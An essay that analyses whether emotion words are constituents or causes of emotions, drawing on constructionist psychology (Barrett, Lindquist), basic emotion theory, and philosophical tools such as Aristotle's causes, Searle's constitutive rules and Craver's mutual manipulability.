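# Do words constitute emotions or only influence them? Constitutive and causal readings of language's role in emotion construction

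## Constructed emotion and the question about words

Most people think of an emotion as something that happens to them, which they may then put into words. A driver cuts in, they get angry, and the word "angry" comes later, if at all. On this view, words can still provoke an emotion, as an insult does, or help a friend understand it, as a description of grief does. But the emotion itself does not depend on the vocabulary of the person who feels it. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, treat this as the common-sense position and point out that many psychologists share it.

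The best-known scientific version is basic emotion theory. Its proponents hold that a few emotions, usually fear, anger, disgust, sadness, happiness and sometimes surprise, evolved as responses to recurring challenges, and that each has its own characteristic pattern of bodily change and behaviour in every culture. Causal appraisal theorists add an earlier step, in which a person evaluates a situation as, for example, a loss or a danger, and this evaluation causes sadness or fear. On both accounts the emotion exists before anybody names it, and the word "fear" plays no part in producing fear.

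Psychological constructionists disagree. They hold that people put emotions together from more general mental ingredients, and some of them think words play a part in this. Among these theories, words have the largest role in Conceptual Act Theory, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett first published in 2006 and has since developed, with Kristen Lindquist and other colleagues, into the theory of constructed emotion.

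### Emotions as compounds

Lindquist and her co-authors explain the idea by comparing emotions to table salt. Sodium is a metal and chlorine is a gas, but together they make a substance with properties that neither has alone, so looking for saltiness in sodium would teach us little about salt. Similarly, fear is more than the sum of its ingredients, none of which is itself fear.

Conceptual Act Theory has three main ingredients. The first is core affect, the general feeling of pleasure or displeasure and of arousal that accompanies the changing state of the body. Lindquist and colleagues compare it to a barometer because it roughly indicates whether things are good or bad for an organism. Core affect is always present, even if only as a faint calm or unease, and constructionists hold that it needs no language, so infants and other animals can have it. The second ingredient is sensation from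 the outside world, such as sights and sounds. The third is concept knowledge, which is what a person has learned about fear, anger and other emotions from other people and from experience. Because all three ingredients also contribute to thoughts, memories and perceptions, constructionists do not expect to find a part of the brain dedicated to producing anger.

In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida say that pleasantness and arousal are necessary features of an emotion but far from sufficient for one, though critics often take constructionists to reduce emotions to these two features. Fear and anger can be equally unpleasant and equally agitated, so something else must distinguish them. In Barrett and Lida's updated theory, the brain works out pleasantness and arousal while making sense of its signals, so a person does not first have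 core affect and then categorise it. The chemical comparison suits the earlier version of the theory better, but both versions require concept knowledge.

### A pounding heart before a speech

A woman is about to give a speech, and her heart pounds and her palms sweat. Her brain senses and represents these changes in her body, a process called interoception, and she feels them as strong arousal, perhaps not clearly pleasant or unpleasant. Meanwhile she sees the lectern and the rows of faces and hears someone read out her name. So far she has no particular emotion, and her heart could pound the same way if she were climbing stairs.

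She makes sense of all this with what she already knows: earlier speeches, other times her heart behaved this way (a horror film, a high balcony), and what the people around her have taught her about which feelings belong to which events. If, given this room and her past, her knowledge of fear fits best, the heartbeat becomes a sign of danger, she sees the audience as judges, and she is ready to get away. If her knowledge of excitement fits better, the same heartbeat becomes a sign that she is ready, and she wants to begin. Constructionists use the term "situated conceptualization" for this use of concept knowledge to give meaning to sensations in a particular context.

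Describing the process in steps makes it sound slower and more deliberate than the theory claims it is. Constructionists think that the brain uses past experience to predict what its signals will be and what they will mean, checks the predictions against the signals that arrive, and corrects them where they fail. This is largely automatic, and the speaker cannot simply choose to be excited, because her body, her history and her surroundings all limit which emotion fits. On this account, her fear is her bodily state as she understands it, not a judgment she makes after feeling a raw bodily state.

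A sceptic could object to the example because fear is usually unpleasant and excitement pleasant, so her two possible emotions differ in core affect as well as in concept. Perhaps the difference in pleasantness alone explains why they are different emotions. Fear and anger make a better pair because both are usually unpleasant. A constructionist can reply that the concept changes the pleasantness too, but that claim needs its own evidence.

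West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, give an example that also shows core affect without an emotion. A hiker sees a long brown object on the path. If she takes it for a stick, she feels little. If she cannot tell what it is, she feels alert and uneasy and looks harder; this is an affective state, but not necessarily fear or any other specific emotion. If she expects snakes in the area and associates them with fear, she predicts a snake, her body prepares to avoid it, and she is afraid. A herpetologist looking for rattlesnakes might also identify it as a snake and be delighted.

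Such cases can be read as a division of labour, in which the body supplies the emotion and concepts supply only the conscious feeling of it. In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) tried to bring the two camps closer together by asking which evolutionary questions each one answers. They concluded that basic emotion theorists are mostly concerned with how emotions evolved and constructionists with what causes them. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), including Lindquist, interpreted this proposal as that division of labour and rejected it, calling the two theories irreconcilable. If they are right that concepts help to make the emotion itself, then whatever words do to concepts may affect the emotion as well.

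### Word, concept, category and instance

"Anger" can stand for several things, and much of the argument about language and emotion depends on which one a speaker means.

The word is a form, the sound of "anger" or its five letters on a page, and someone who knows no English can copy it out. The concept is what a person knows about anger and uses to recognise or produce it. The category is the set of episodes that a community groups together as anger, though no member will ever hear about most of them. An instance is one episode, such as a tenant's anger at her landlord on a particular morning. Barrett and Lida complain that scientists routinely say "an emotion" without specifying whether they mean a category or an instance. They trace the habit to William James, who argued in the late nineteenth century that emotions are perceptions of bodily change.

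Concepts are the least familiar of the four because constructionists do not think of them as dictionary entries. Lindquist and colleagues describe a person's concept of fear as a large store of remembered and learned cases. It may include a knot in the stomach, an urge to flee, snakes and cliffs, but also clowns, public humiliation or, for some people, smiling. Two speakers who share the word may therefore have rather different concepts. On this account, thinking of sadness partly means re-enacting the bodily feeling of being heavy and drained, and recalling the places where one lost something. The concept also includes more abstract knowledge, such as that sadness is about loss.

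A claim about words and emotions can be about an emotion concept or about a particular instance of the emotion. A child might need the word "anger" to build the concept, but the word might play no part in an instance of anger forty years later. Or someone might say "you're angry" during an argument and change that instance without changing the listener's concept.

A person can feel an emotion herself, which psychologists call emotion experience, or see one in someone else, which they call emotion perception. Constructionists explain both with the same ingredients. In emotion experience, a person uses concept knowledge and her surroundings to make sense of her own body, while in emotion perception she uses them to make sense of another person's movements. Lindquist and colleagues give the example of someone on a roller coaster with wide eyes, a gaping mouth and white knuckles. An onlooker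 who knows the person is on a roller coaster may see fear in the face, even if the onlooker's own heart isn't pounding.

A person can perceive an emotion in a creature that isn't experiencing one. Barrett and Lida imagine a scientist who watches a fly freeze, a rat run and a human gasp, and who classes all three as fear because each animal is protecting itself from a threat. The scientist perceives fear each time, but the fly may not experience it. Barrett and Lida doubt that a fly's brain can represent a goal as abstract as protection from threat. Similarly, an experiment in which words change how someone sorts photographs of faces is evidence about perception, and conclusions about what anyone feels require a further argument.

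### Why anger might need a word when apples do not

Constructionists accept that words help people learn many kinds of categories. Their special claim about emotion rests on a distinction between what Barrett and Lida call concrete and abstract categories. Apples form a concrete category because they look and taste alike, and a child who has met a dozen of them can group them without being told to. Food is an abstract category, whose members share a function without sharing a physical form. A grasshopper is food in one place and a pest in another, and a dandelion may be salad, a weed or a flower depending on what somebody wants with it.

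Constructionists think emotions, like food, are categories whose members vary widely. A person in anger may scowl and shout, but people also cry in anger, freeze, or laugh, and the aim may be to remove an obstacle, punish someone, win a contest or belong to a group. Blood pressure need not change in the same way each time, and anger is sometimes even pleasant. Barrett and Lida make the same point about fear from research on rodents. Researchers have used the word "fear" for several responses to threat in rats and mice, which may avoid a place, freeze, kick bedding at the threatening object, or jump on it and bite. The response depends on how certain the threat is and whether the animal can escape, and different brain circuits support the different behaviours.

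This variety creates a problem for the learner. A child sees her father shout at a frozen computer, and on another day she sees her mother go quiet after an insult. The faces and voices have little in common, but both times somebody says "angry". Lindquist and colleagues call the word the "glue" of the concept. They propose that it links episodes of anger as physical likeness links apples, so that the child stores both episodes together and can treat the next one as another instance.

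They also call it an "essence place-holder", a phrase from the developmental psychologist Fei Xu. On this view, a shared name leads a learner to assume that the things it names have something important in common, before she knows what it is. People used the word "gold" this way for thousands of years before chemists could say what makes a metal gold. Constructionists think there is nothing similar to discover about anger, because its instances share no fixed pattern in the body, the face or the brain. James had already warned in 1890 that when we have a word for a group of phenomena, we tend to suppose that a thing lies behind them. This tendency would explain both how people can learn the concept of anger and why they are so sure that anger is a single natural thing.

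The more the instances of anger vary, the more the category needs a word to hold them together. Basic emotion theorists accept that expressions of anger vary, but they describe them as a family around a typical case and attribute much of the remaining variation to context, people's efforts to control themselves, or local rules about which emotions people may show. If they are right, a child could learn the category from faces and voices, much as she learns the category of apples by seeing them, and the word would be useful but not necessary.

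Even if constructionists are right that instances of an emotion vary widely, something other than words could unite them. Lindquist and colleagues themselves give a large role to situations. People generally understand and remember abstract words more slowly than concrete ones, but the gap closes when the words come with a situation. Instances of sadness may belong together because they involve loss, even if people's facial expressions differ. Barrett and Lida go further, arguing that an abstract feature such as a shared goal makes instances of a category equivalent. They hold that words are especially useful for learning such categories, which does not make words necessary. A bright enough learner might notice that people who have been thwarted tend to do something about it, and group those episodes without ever hearing "anger". Whether real children learn this way or need the words is an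 empirical question, and in 2015 Lindquist and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet tested their hypothesis directly on infants learning emotion categories.

The glue idea also leaves the role of words unsettled. Words are not listed among the ingredients, which are core affect, outside sensations and concept knowledge, but enter through the last of these. Lindquist and colleagues write that language is "constitutive" of emotion, and also that it "supports" the concept knowledge people use to make emotions. They also hold that the brain's language system is separate from the system for embodied concepts, though closely tied to it. Elsewhere they compare language to scaffolding, which, unlike the glue in a chair, is removed once the structure can stand.

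Psychologists have distinguished four views of how language relates to emotion, and constructionists do not all hold the same one. The comparison with salt shows the difference between the two most relevant here. Chlorine is part of the salt, whereas the heat that started the reaction only helped produce it, even if the salt would not have formed without that heat. Similarly, when the woman at the lectern is afraid, the word "fear" could be part of her fear or something separate that influenced it.

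## What it means to say that words constitute emotions

Twelve people constitute a jury, and hydrogen and oxygen constitute water. In both cases, "constitute" means "make up". Psychologists who write that words constitute emotions sometimes use the verb in this sense, but sometimes they seem to mean only that words have a large effect on emotions. An experiment can support one of these claims without being evidence for or against the other.

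### Four views

Constructionists have sorted the possible relations between language and emotion into four views. One of these, the non-interactive view, holds that words name or communicate emotions that form without them. As an example, Shablack and Lindquist cite the basic emotion theorist Paul Ekman and Daniel Cordaro, who wrote in 2011 that language and emotion are independent of each other. For emotion perception, this view implies that people read emotions off faces. In *What's in a Word?*, Lindquist and Gendron (2013) describe this as a belief in a code, in which one person's facial muscles encode anger and an onlooker decodes it regardless of which emotion words the onlooker knows.

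This view allows that language can set off an emotion. A telegram about a death causes grief through its news, and supporters of the view deny only that the word "grief", or knowing what it means, contributes to the reader's grief. The terms can be confusing because Lindquist (2017) describes rival theories on which language "only interacts with emotion", as a stimulus that provokes it or as a label that people attach afterwards. Most of these theories count as non-interactive under the four-way scheme.

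On the interactive view, which is the causal reading, emotion words help cause emotions but are not part of them. Suppose a woman has told herself all week that she is tired, until a friend says, "You sound resentful." She starts to think about the colleague who left her with the work, and by evening she is resentful. On this view, the friend's word turned her attention to the colleague, and thinking about the colleague made her resentful. The friend's tone of voice might have influenced her in the same way.

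Suppose a woman has a low, unpleasant feeling and, after a friend speaks, comes to understand it as resentment. On the constitutive view, the word "resentment", or the concept it supports, is part of her emotion. The feeling and her understanding of it together make up the resentment.

The constitutive view doesn't imply determinism, the view that language by itself fixes which emotions people have. If determinism were true, speakers of a language with no word for resentment could never be resentful. On the constitutive view, a word could be an ingredient of an emotion while the person's body and situation determined much of what the emotion was like, just as chlorine forms different salts with sodium and potassium.

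The middle two of the four views cannot be ranked by how much language matters in each. A cause can be indispensable without being an ingredient, as parents are to a child. An ingredient can also make very little difference, like a pinch of sugar in a loaf of bread. Finding that words had an enormous effect on emotions would therefore not by itself favour the constitutive reading, and finding a small effect would not rule it out.

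The views could also be true of different episodes. Parkinson, in *Cross-Cultural Calibration of Words and Emotions* (2023), distinguishes three things that emotion words do: describe emotions, shape how people perceive them, and influence whoever hears the words. He thinks these uses can occur together and depend on one another. For example, "I'm angry with you" may prompt an apology partly because "anger" describes a response to something blameworthy. A word might therefore name one episode of anger after it was over and help to make another. The two extreme views rule this out, since on one of them words *only* name emotions and on the other language *alone* fixes them. A single good counterexample would refute either, so most of the serious disagreement is about the two views in between.

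### The sculptor and the bronze

Constructionists compare the middle two views to Aristotle's distinction between efficient and material causes, two of the several ways he thought we can explain why something is as it is. A statue's efficient cause is the sculptor who made it, and its material cause is the bronze it consists of. Once finished, the statue no longer depends on the sculptor, but it cannot exist without the bronze. On the causal reading words are like the sculptor, and on the constitutive reading they are like the bronze. Modern English mostly uses "cause" for efficient causes, so two people can disagree about whether words "cause" emotions when one is thinking of efficient causes and the other of material ones.

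The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth found the same ambiguity in appraisal theory. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, such as a tenant's belief that her landlord is to blame for the broken heating. Theorists say that appraisals cause emotions, which could mean that blaming the landlord triggers the tenant's anger. Ellsworth proposed instead that the appraisal is an ingredient of the emotion, so that blaming him is part of being angry with him. If the tenant then learns that the landlord did nothing wrong, she may stay angry at him for a while if blame was only a trigger. But if blame was an ingredient, whatever she still feels is no longer anger at him, though it may be just as unpleasant.

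Psychologists have the same disagreement about concepts and about thought. Some think that concepts consist of sensory and motor representations, so that the concept of a hammer is partly a re-enactment of gripping one. Others think that concepts are separate from these representations and only interact with them. Similarly, many who agree that language shapes thought disagree about whether thinking takes place in language or is only influenced by it.

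An instance of fear is an event, and events have a different kind of part from objects such as a bronze statue. When a string quartet performs, the cellist's playing is part of the performance, while the previous day's rehearsal is an important cause of the performance but not part of it. To call a word an ingredient of an instance of fear is to say that it contributes as the cellist's playing does. If words contributed only as rehearsals do, they would be causes, even if there could be no fear without them.

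A theory can hold that language matters a great deal to emotions without holding that words are part of them. Reisenzein and Junge (2011), who explain emotions by a person's beliefs and desires, hold that natural language plays a highly important role in generating emotions. But they think the language that human emotions require is a language of thought, a language-like system of mental representation distinct from English, German or any other language that people speak. On such a theory, a student might need a language of thought to be afraid of next month's exam, but not the word "fear".

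### The concept, the episode or the category

The claim that words constitute emotions could be about emotion concepts, emotion instances or emotion categories. It can be true of any one of these while being false of the others.

The word "anger" could be part of what someone knows about anger, and so part of her concept of it, without being part of any instance of her anger. Her knowledge of her home town includes its name, but she can walk from the station to her mother's house without using the name. Similarly, her brain might draw on memories of past quarrels to make sense of a new one without using the word "anger."

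A word could also be part of an instance of emotion without belonging to the concept the person uses. This follows from what Parkinson calls the pragmatic view. He argues that emotions help people align how they stand towards each other and towards what is happening. Saying "I'm furious with you" is one way of doing this, and scowling or slamming a door may be others. The utterance would then be part of the anger, much as the slammed door is, rather than a comment on it. This applies only to anger that somebody puts into words, but it would be true even if the speaker had learned to recognise anger entirely by watching faces.

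An instance of emotion can be felt in oneself or perceived in someone else, and a word could be part of one kind of instance without being part of the other. Lindquist, Satpute and Gendron (2015), in *Does language do more than communicate emotion?*, write that language helps to constitute emotion by "cohering sensations into specific perceptions" of anger, disgust or fear. Accepting this claim about emotions perceived in other people's faces leaves open whether it also holds for emotions a person feels, when the sensations include their own pounding heart.

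The category is the hardest of the three to picture. Parkinson asks whether "Schadenfreude" refers to a specific feeling or simply to pleasure that someone has when a person they dislike suffers. If it refers only to pleasure in those circumstances, German speakers would have a category that other people lack, even though their pleasure would feel the same as anyone else's.

Parkinson finds a harder version of the problem in Scheidecker's research on the Malagasy language of Madagascar, which has several words for kinds of anger, or *seky*. People mostly used some of them in stories about retaliation between people of the same age and gender who were not closely related, and others in stories about a senior disciplining a junior. One man said he was less likely to hold back from hitting a stranger in retaliation than from hitting a relative he was disciplining. Parkinson asks whether these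 are one emotion that people control differently in different company, or two emotions, each including its own kind of control. If control is part of an emotion, a rule about when to hold back helps constitute the emotion. If control acts on the emotion from outside, the rule only influences it, and the different words need not correspond to different emotions.

### Emotions and money

Barrett's "Emotions are real" gives a more general account of how categories might depend on words. Critics often object to constructionists that if emotions have no fixed pattern in the face, body or brain, they must be illusions. Barrett answers that emotions are real in the way that money is real. A banknote is money because people collectively treat such pieces of paper as money, not because of any physical property, and this treatment gives it powers, such as buying lunch, that paper doesn't have by itself.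 Similarly, she argues, a racing heart and a scowl become anger when people share the concept of anger and treat such events as instances of it, and the anger can then explain the person's behaviour, justify it or call for an apology.

The comparison draws on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate something people could do anyway, as the rule to drive on the left regulates driving, and rules that create the thing they govern. Chess is the standard example of the second kind, because without its rules people could push pieces of wood around a board but could not checkmate anyone. Searle called these constitutive rules and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain piece of paper (X) counts as a ten-pound note (Y) in the United Kingdom (C). He thought such rules depend on language, because something can have a status like this only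 if people can represent it as having that status. For anger, X might be a high-arousal, unpleasant state that follows an insult, Y would be anger, and C would be a community that has the concept of anger.

Searle also imagined a banknote that slips from the printing press into a crack in the floor. Nobody ever spends it or even thinks about it, but it is still money, because the rule covers every note of its type. If anger is like money, an outburst could count as anger even if nobody, including the person who had it, ever applied the word or the concept to it. A community's word could thus be essential to the category while playing no part in a particular instance.

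Searle's sense of "constitutive" also differs from the sense in which Aristotle's bronze constitutes a statue. The rule that makes paper into money is not an ingredient of the banknote. So two psychologists who say that words constitute emotions may be making different claims. One may mean that emotions are socially real, and the other that words are an ingredient of every feeling of anger. The first would look at what the community does, while the second would have to find a contribution from the word in the angry person's mind or brain.

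The comparison with money has an obvious weakness, which is that people who forgot the word "fear" would still run away from bears, whereas if everyone forgot about money, only paper and metal would remain. Constructionists can accept this, since they don't think that running, a pounding heart or displeasure requires language. They claim that without the word, people would stop grouping the flight from the bear with dread of a medical result or nerves before a wedding. That is plausible, but a basic emotion theorist can answer that at least some of these episodes already formed a natural group, which people noticed and named. The money comparison illustrates what it would be like for emotions to be socially real, but the argument that they are has to come from the variety of their instances.

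### How much the emotion would need the word

The constitutive claim also comes in several strengths. In the strongest version, nobody is angry unless the word "anger", or at least its meaning, is active at the time. Words would then be an ingredient of every instance of emotion, as chlorine is of table salt.

A weaker claim is that words are a usual ingredient of emotions, but other things can take their place. Bricks are part of many walls, though other walls are made of stone. Similarly, the word "anger" might be part of most adults' anger, while a remembered scene or gesture plays the same role in someone who has no access to the word. This claim is still constitutive, because an ingredient doesn't have to be necessary. A single case of wordless anger would therefore refute only the strongest constitutive claim, that emotions always require words.

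The weakest claim is that words are necessary only for building the concept. Gendron and Barrett (2018) write that people use language to build emotion concepts from early in development. Frye and Lindquist, in *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, argue that the concepts children learn through language "seed" the brain's emotional predictions for the rest of their lives. This could all be true even if the word played no role in any adult instance of anger. The word would then be a cause of the anger, perhaps an indispensable one, rather than part of it. An intermediate possibility is that words also maintain the concept, so that an adult who lost them would still feel anger at first but would find it less and less distinct from other unpleasant states over the years.

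Even a distant cause can help to make something what it is. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so a burn from a lamp isn't sunburn even if a doctor couldn't tell the two apart. Perhaps a concept likewise counts as the concept of anger only if the person learned it from a community that talks about anger. Someone who grouped the same episodes without help would have something that worked the same way but wasn't strictly the concept of anger. This would make words essential by definition without making them ingredients, and it would not affect how anybody felt.

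### From words to concepts to emotions

The usual argument for the constitutive reading is that words support emotion concepts, and emotion concepts are ingredients of emotions, so words are ingredients of emotions. This conclusion looks reasonable if "support" means that words are parts of concepts. But it doesn't follow if "support" means that words help people acquire or use concepts. Millers, for example, help to make flour, which is an ingredient of bread, but that doesn't make millers an ingredient of bread.

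"Support", "scaffold" and "constitute" often occur close together, which makes them easy to confuse. The introduction to *Embodied language of emotions*, a study of blind and sighted people, summarizes constructionism as the view that language "is constitutive of emotional experiences and perception", then explains that language "scaffolds concept knowledge" and so helps people acquire abstract concepts. By itself, this explanation is causal. It could support a constitutive claim only with the further premise that language remains part of the emotion after helping people acquire the concept.

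A constructionist could supply this premise by saying that an emotion concept is a network of associated knowledge that includes the word along with bodily sensations, scenes and actions. The word would then be part of the concept, not just an aid to it. But a person uses only a small part of what she knows on any one occasion, so a word in the stored concept may not be used in a given instance of emotion. The argument also needs the brain to use the word in that instance, and only evidence about such instances can establish that it does.

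An infant or an animal that grouped episodes of anger by the goals involved would have the concept of anger, but it would be odd to say that it therefore had the word. Treating a word as identical to its meaning, and its meaning as identical to the concept, would be simpler, but it would make the step from concepts to words trivial. One criticism of constructionist accounts is that they draw no clear boundary between words and concepts, which makes it hard to say what the claim about words adds to the claim about concepts.

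### Tests for constitution

Philosophers have proposed ways for scientists to tell an ingredient from an outside influence. The best known is Carl Craver's, which he calls mutual manipulability. He developed it for mechanisms in neuroscience, such as the one that lets a rat find its way through a maze. On his account, a component's activity is relevant to what a mechanism does if the component is part of the mechanism, changing the component's activity changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes the component's activity. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, meets these conditions for navigation. Damage to it makes rats get lost, and getting rats to navigate changes the activity of its cells.

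The condition that changing the whole must also change the part excludes mere background conditions. If someone's heart stops, she can no longer solve a crossword, but nobody thinks the heart is part of how she solves it, and giving her another clue hardly affects her heartbeat. To show that words constitute emotions, an experimenter would have to show both that interfering with a word changes the emotion and that inducing the emotion changes the word's activity, even when nobody has mentioned the word.

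One of Craver's conditions is that the component be part of the mechanism, but we are still trying to find out whether words are part of emotions. His proposal is more useful when we already know what is inside a system, such as the cells in an organ, and need to know which parts matter.

Feedback is another problem, because two separate things that influence each other can pass both manipulation tests. In a marital quarrel, each spouse's anger feeds the other's. If a third person calms one of them, the other calms down too, even though his anger is not part of hers. Constructionists themselves hold that the brain constantly revises its predictions in light of incoming signals, so we should expect influence in both directions whether words are parts of emotions or only influence them strongly.

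Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, among other philosophers, raised a more technical objection. An ideal experimental intervention changes one thing and affects everything else only through that thing. But if the meaning of "fear" is part of a person's fear, an experimenter cannot change her fear and thereby cause a change in her use of the meaning, because changing the whole already involves changing some of its parts. Such an intervention is called "fat-handed" because it directly changes several things at once. Similarly, in practice, a film of a snake shown to frighten volunteers may also bring the word "fear" to mind directly. It would then be hard to know whether the fear included the word or whether the film had separately produced both.

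Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa warned against a related mistake in the debate about whether the mind extends beyond the head. Some philosophers had argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if she relies on it closely enough. Adams and Aizawa replied that close causal connection, or coupling, is not constitution. A mathematician may need a pencil for a long calculation, but the pencil isn't thinking. They added that nobody can say where thinking stops without an account of what makes a process thinking.

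The objection is still relevant to words even though they, unlike notebooks, are in people's heads, because plenty of things in the head are not part of a given emotion. Here too, we need a prior account of what makes something part of an emotion. Constructionists have one on which concepts are ingredients by definition, and words will be too if the argument from concepts to words works. A basic emotion theorist, for whom the evolved response is already the emotion, will count the same effects of concepts as outside influences. Each side can therefore describe the other's experimental results in its own terms.

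The dispute is probably partly about definitions. If the two sides agreed about everything that happens in a person's mind and body from an insult to an apology, and disagreed only about which part of that sequence was the anger, they would be arguing about a definition. But they also disagree about what happens when a person has no access to the concepts of anger and fear. A basic emotion theorist expects the two emotions to remain distinct in the person's body, behaviour and experience, though the person may not know what to call them. A constructionist expects an unpleasant agitation that isn't specifically either.

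### "Change the word and the emotion changes"

The most common evidence in this field comes from experiments in which psychologists change people's access to a word and look for a change in the emotion. For example, an experimenter might get some volunteers to think about the word "excitement" just before a speech and others to think about "fear", and find that the two groups then feel and behave differently.

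Both readings predict this result. On the causal reading, the word "fear" directs the speakers' attention to the critics in the front row, and they become more afraid, as they would if someone had pointed at the critics. On the constitutive reading, the experimenter has replaced one ingredient of the emotion with another, so the emotion should be different. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. This result is about equally probable on both readings, so it does little to favour either.

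The experiment does count against the non-interactive reading, provided that the psychologists measure something other than what people say. Volunteers who have just thought about the word "fear" may use it more even if their feelings are no different. Lindquist (2021), in *Language and Emotion*, grants that much of the research on semantics, bilingual speakers and children leaves open this kind of superficial effect, where language has an influence only afterward, during communication. Her case against it relies on experiments that make a word briefly more or less available and then give people a task that doesn't involve naming an emotion, such as matching faces. If these experiments are sound, they are good evidence that words do more than report emotions, but a word can affect the emotion itself early on and still be only a cause of it.

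Removing the word altogether has the same problem, because some causes have to keep operating for their effects to last. A pan of water stops boiling soon after we turn off the gas, though the flame was never part of the water. If an emotion fades when the word becomes unavailable, the word may have been an ingredient of the emotion or a cause that sustained it.

Chemists can distinguish the constituents of salt from its causes by analysing the finished product, which contains chlorine but not the heat used to make it. The closest equivalent for emotions would be to look for traces of word meaning in the brain during emotions that nobody has asked the person to name. Finding them would favour the constitutive reading somewhat, because that reading requires the meaning to be present during the emotion, whereas on the causal reading the meaning may already have had its effect and faded. The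 evidence would not be conclusive, because a word can accompany an emotion without being part of it.

What a person has lost also matters. Repeating a word many times makes its meaning fade for a few moments, but the person keeps the rest of her knowledge about the emotion. Some patients with brain damage cannot find the word but still know what it means. In semantic dementia, a disease that erodes word meaning, patients lose conceptual knowledge as well, so a change in their emotions could result from losing the concepts, whether or not losing the words contributes.

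The table shows what each reading predicts about specific emotions such as anger and fear. It leaves out core affect because constructionists expect that a person who lost every emotion word would still feel good or bad, calm or agitated. The causal reading and the reading of words as replaceable ingredients make very similar predictions, so they would be hard to tell apart by only removing and adding words. The reading that every instance of an emotion needs its word is much easier to test, because one person who had no emotion words but still showed a clear difference between anger and fear would refute it.

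| Reading | If people lose the words | If people gain or hear the words | If people never learn the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive: words only name emotions | Emotions stay the same, but people struggle to name them | People name emotions better, and the emotions stay the same | People have the full range of emotions without names for them |
| Causal: words influence emotions from outside | Emotions continue, but may be weaker, slower or less distinct | Emotions change in strength, timing or kind | Emotions still develop, perhaps with fewer fine distinctions |
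| Constitutive, with the word in every instance | Specific emotions stop | A new word can make a new emotion possible | No specific emotions develop |
| Constitutive, with the word as a replaceable ingredient | Emotions become less distinct, and recover if a scene or memory supplies the same knowledge | Emotions become more distinct, above all where the situation gives few clues | Specific emotions develop later or unevenly, by other routes |
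| Words needed only to build the concept | Adults' emotions hardly change as long as the concept survives | Familiar words change little, but a new word can teach a concept that later works without it | No specific emotions develop |
| Deterministic: language alone fixes emotions | The emotions disappear, whatever the body and situation | The emotion follows the word, whatever the body and situation | People have no emotion for which they lack a word |

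## Which reading constructionists defend

Lindquist has argued since 2009 that language is an ingredient of emotion, but she has not always meant the same thing. In some places she writes as if nobody could be angry without the word "anger", or at least its meaning. In others she claims only that words help people learn and use the concept of anger, which a supporter of the causal reading could accept. Which reading she defends depends largely on whether "language" refers to emotion words or to the knowledge that people acquire with the help of words, and she uses it for both, sometimes on the same page.

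### Flour, not icing

Lindquist made her boldest statement in *Language is Powerful* (2009), a reply to the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who objected to researchers describing everyone's emotions with the words of one language. Wierzbicka wanted to use a Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a small set of simple meanings that she believes all languages share. Researchers could then remove whatever is peculiar to English from a concept like sadness and keep the universal meaning. Lindquist objected that this treats language like the icing on a cake, which a baker can scrape off, when it is more like the flour. "Language constitutes emotion," she wrote, and removing it leaves no emotion, just as leaving out the flour leaves no cake.

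Taken literally, this is the strongest constitutive claim, that every instance of emotion contains language. But in the same article, Lindquist lists only two ingredients of emotion, core affect and conceptual knowledge. Language matters because it grounds this knowledge and largely determines which emotion concepts a person has. So perhaps the flour in the comparison is the concept, which language helps produce. The comparison also allows for substitutes for flour, such as ground almonds, though Lindquist doesn't discuss them.

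Lindquist's examples concern people with different vocabularies. Wierzbicka had compared translations of a Bible passage in which Jesus is in distress. He is *perilypos* in Greek and "sorrowful" in English, while a Russian Bible has *smertnaja muka*, roughly "mortal torment". Lindquist holds that readers who understand his state in these different ways arrive at entirely different emotions, and that people do the same with their own core affect. On her account, people have an emotion when they conceptualise their core affect, in a split second, as one of the emotions their language encodes. If this is literally true, they can't have an emotion their language doesn't encode. This comes close to determinism about their range of emotions, though their bodies and situations still affect which of these emotions they have on a given occasion.

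Lindquist acknowledged that no study had directly tested whether language shapes people's experience of emotion as it happens. Even this hypothesis was weaker than her conclusion, because language could shape an experience without being part of it. She argued against the view that language affects emotion only "after the fact", but did not consider that a word might influence an emotion as it forms and still be separate from it. Because she left out this causal reading, any early influence of words could look like evidence that words are ingredients of emotion.

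### Words as context

Four years later, Lindquist and Gendron made the narrower claim that language plays a constitutive role in emotion *perception*. Their reason was the one behind the "glue" idea, that instances of anger have too little in common to form a category unless a word links them.

This argument concerns the category of anger and doesn't show that the word contributes each time someone sees an angry face. To support that claim, Lindquist and Gendron add that emotion words are always available in the minds of healthy adults, even when nobody has mentioned them, and so can serve as a "context" that turns facial movements into a perception of anger. But words can be available without being used, as most of a person's vocabulary is at any moment. A context also usually affects something without being part of it, as a white wall makes a grey square look darker.

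They also argue from brain imaging. If language had only a superficial role, they reason, a change in the emotion that people see in a face should change activity only in the regions that retrieve words. They cite studies in which activity also changed in visual regions. If these studies are right, they count against the idea that people perceive the emotion first and name it afterwards. But a word that influenced perception early enough, without being part of it, would also change activity in visual regions. As in 2009, Lindquist was ruling out the non-interactive view and calling what remained constitutive.

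### Two articles in one month

In April 2015, Lindquist published two articles that differ on whether words constitute the emotions people feel. *Does language do more than communicate emotion?*, written with colleagues, says that emotion words help constitute perceptions of emotion "and perhaps even emotional experiences". *The role of language in emotion*, written with MacCormack and Shablack, calls language constitutive of both, without the "perhaps". Lindquist had probably not changed her mind, since both appeared in the same month. She and her co-authors explain in the more cautious article that most research had been on perception because experimenters can control pictures more easily than sensations in someone's body. Their theory makes the same prediction for perception and experience, so the "perhaps" probably reflects a lack of evidence about experience.

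The cautious article also contains both the constitutive and the causal reading. It describes language as playing a constitutive role "by interacting with sensory information" while an emotion forms. This is consistent with the constitutive view, because ingredients can interact with each other, as sodium and chlorine do when they form salt. On the interactive view, language interacts with the emotion itself. The article's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the constitutive reading. It states that linguistic concepts interact with what people see to "influence the emotion" they perceive in a face, and an ingredient isn't normally said to influence the thing it helps make up.

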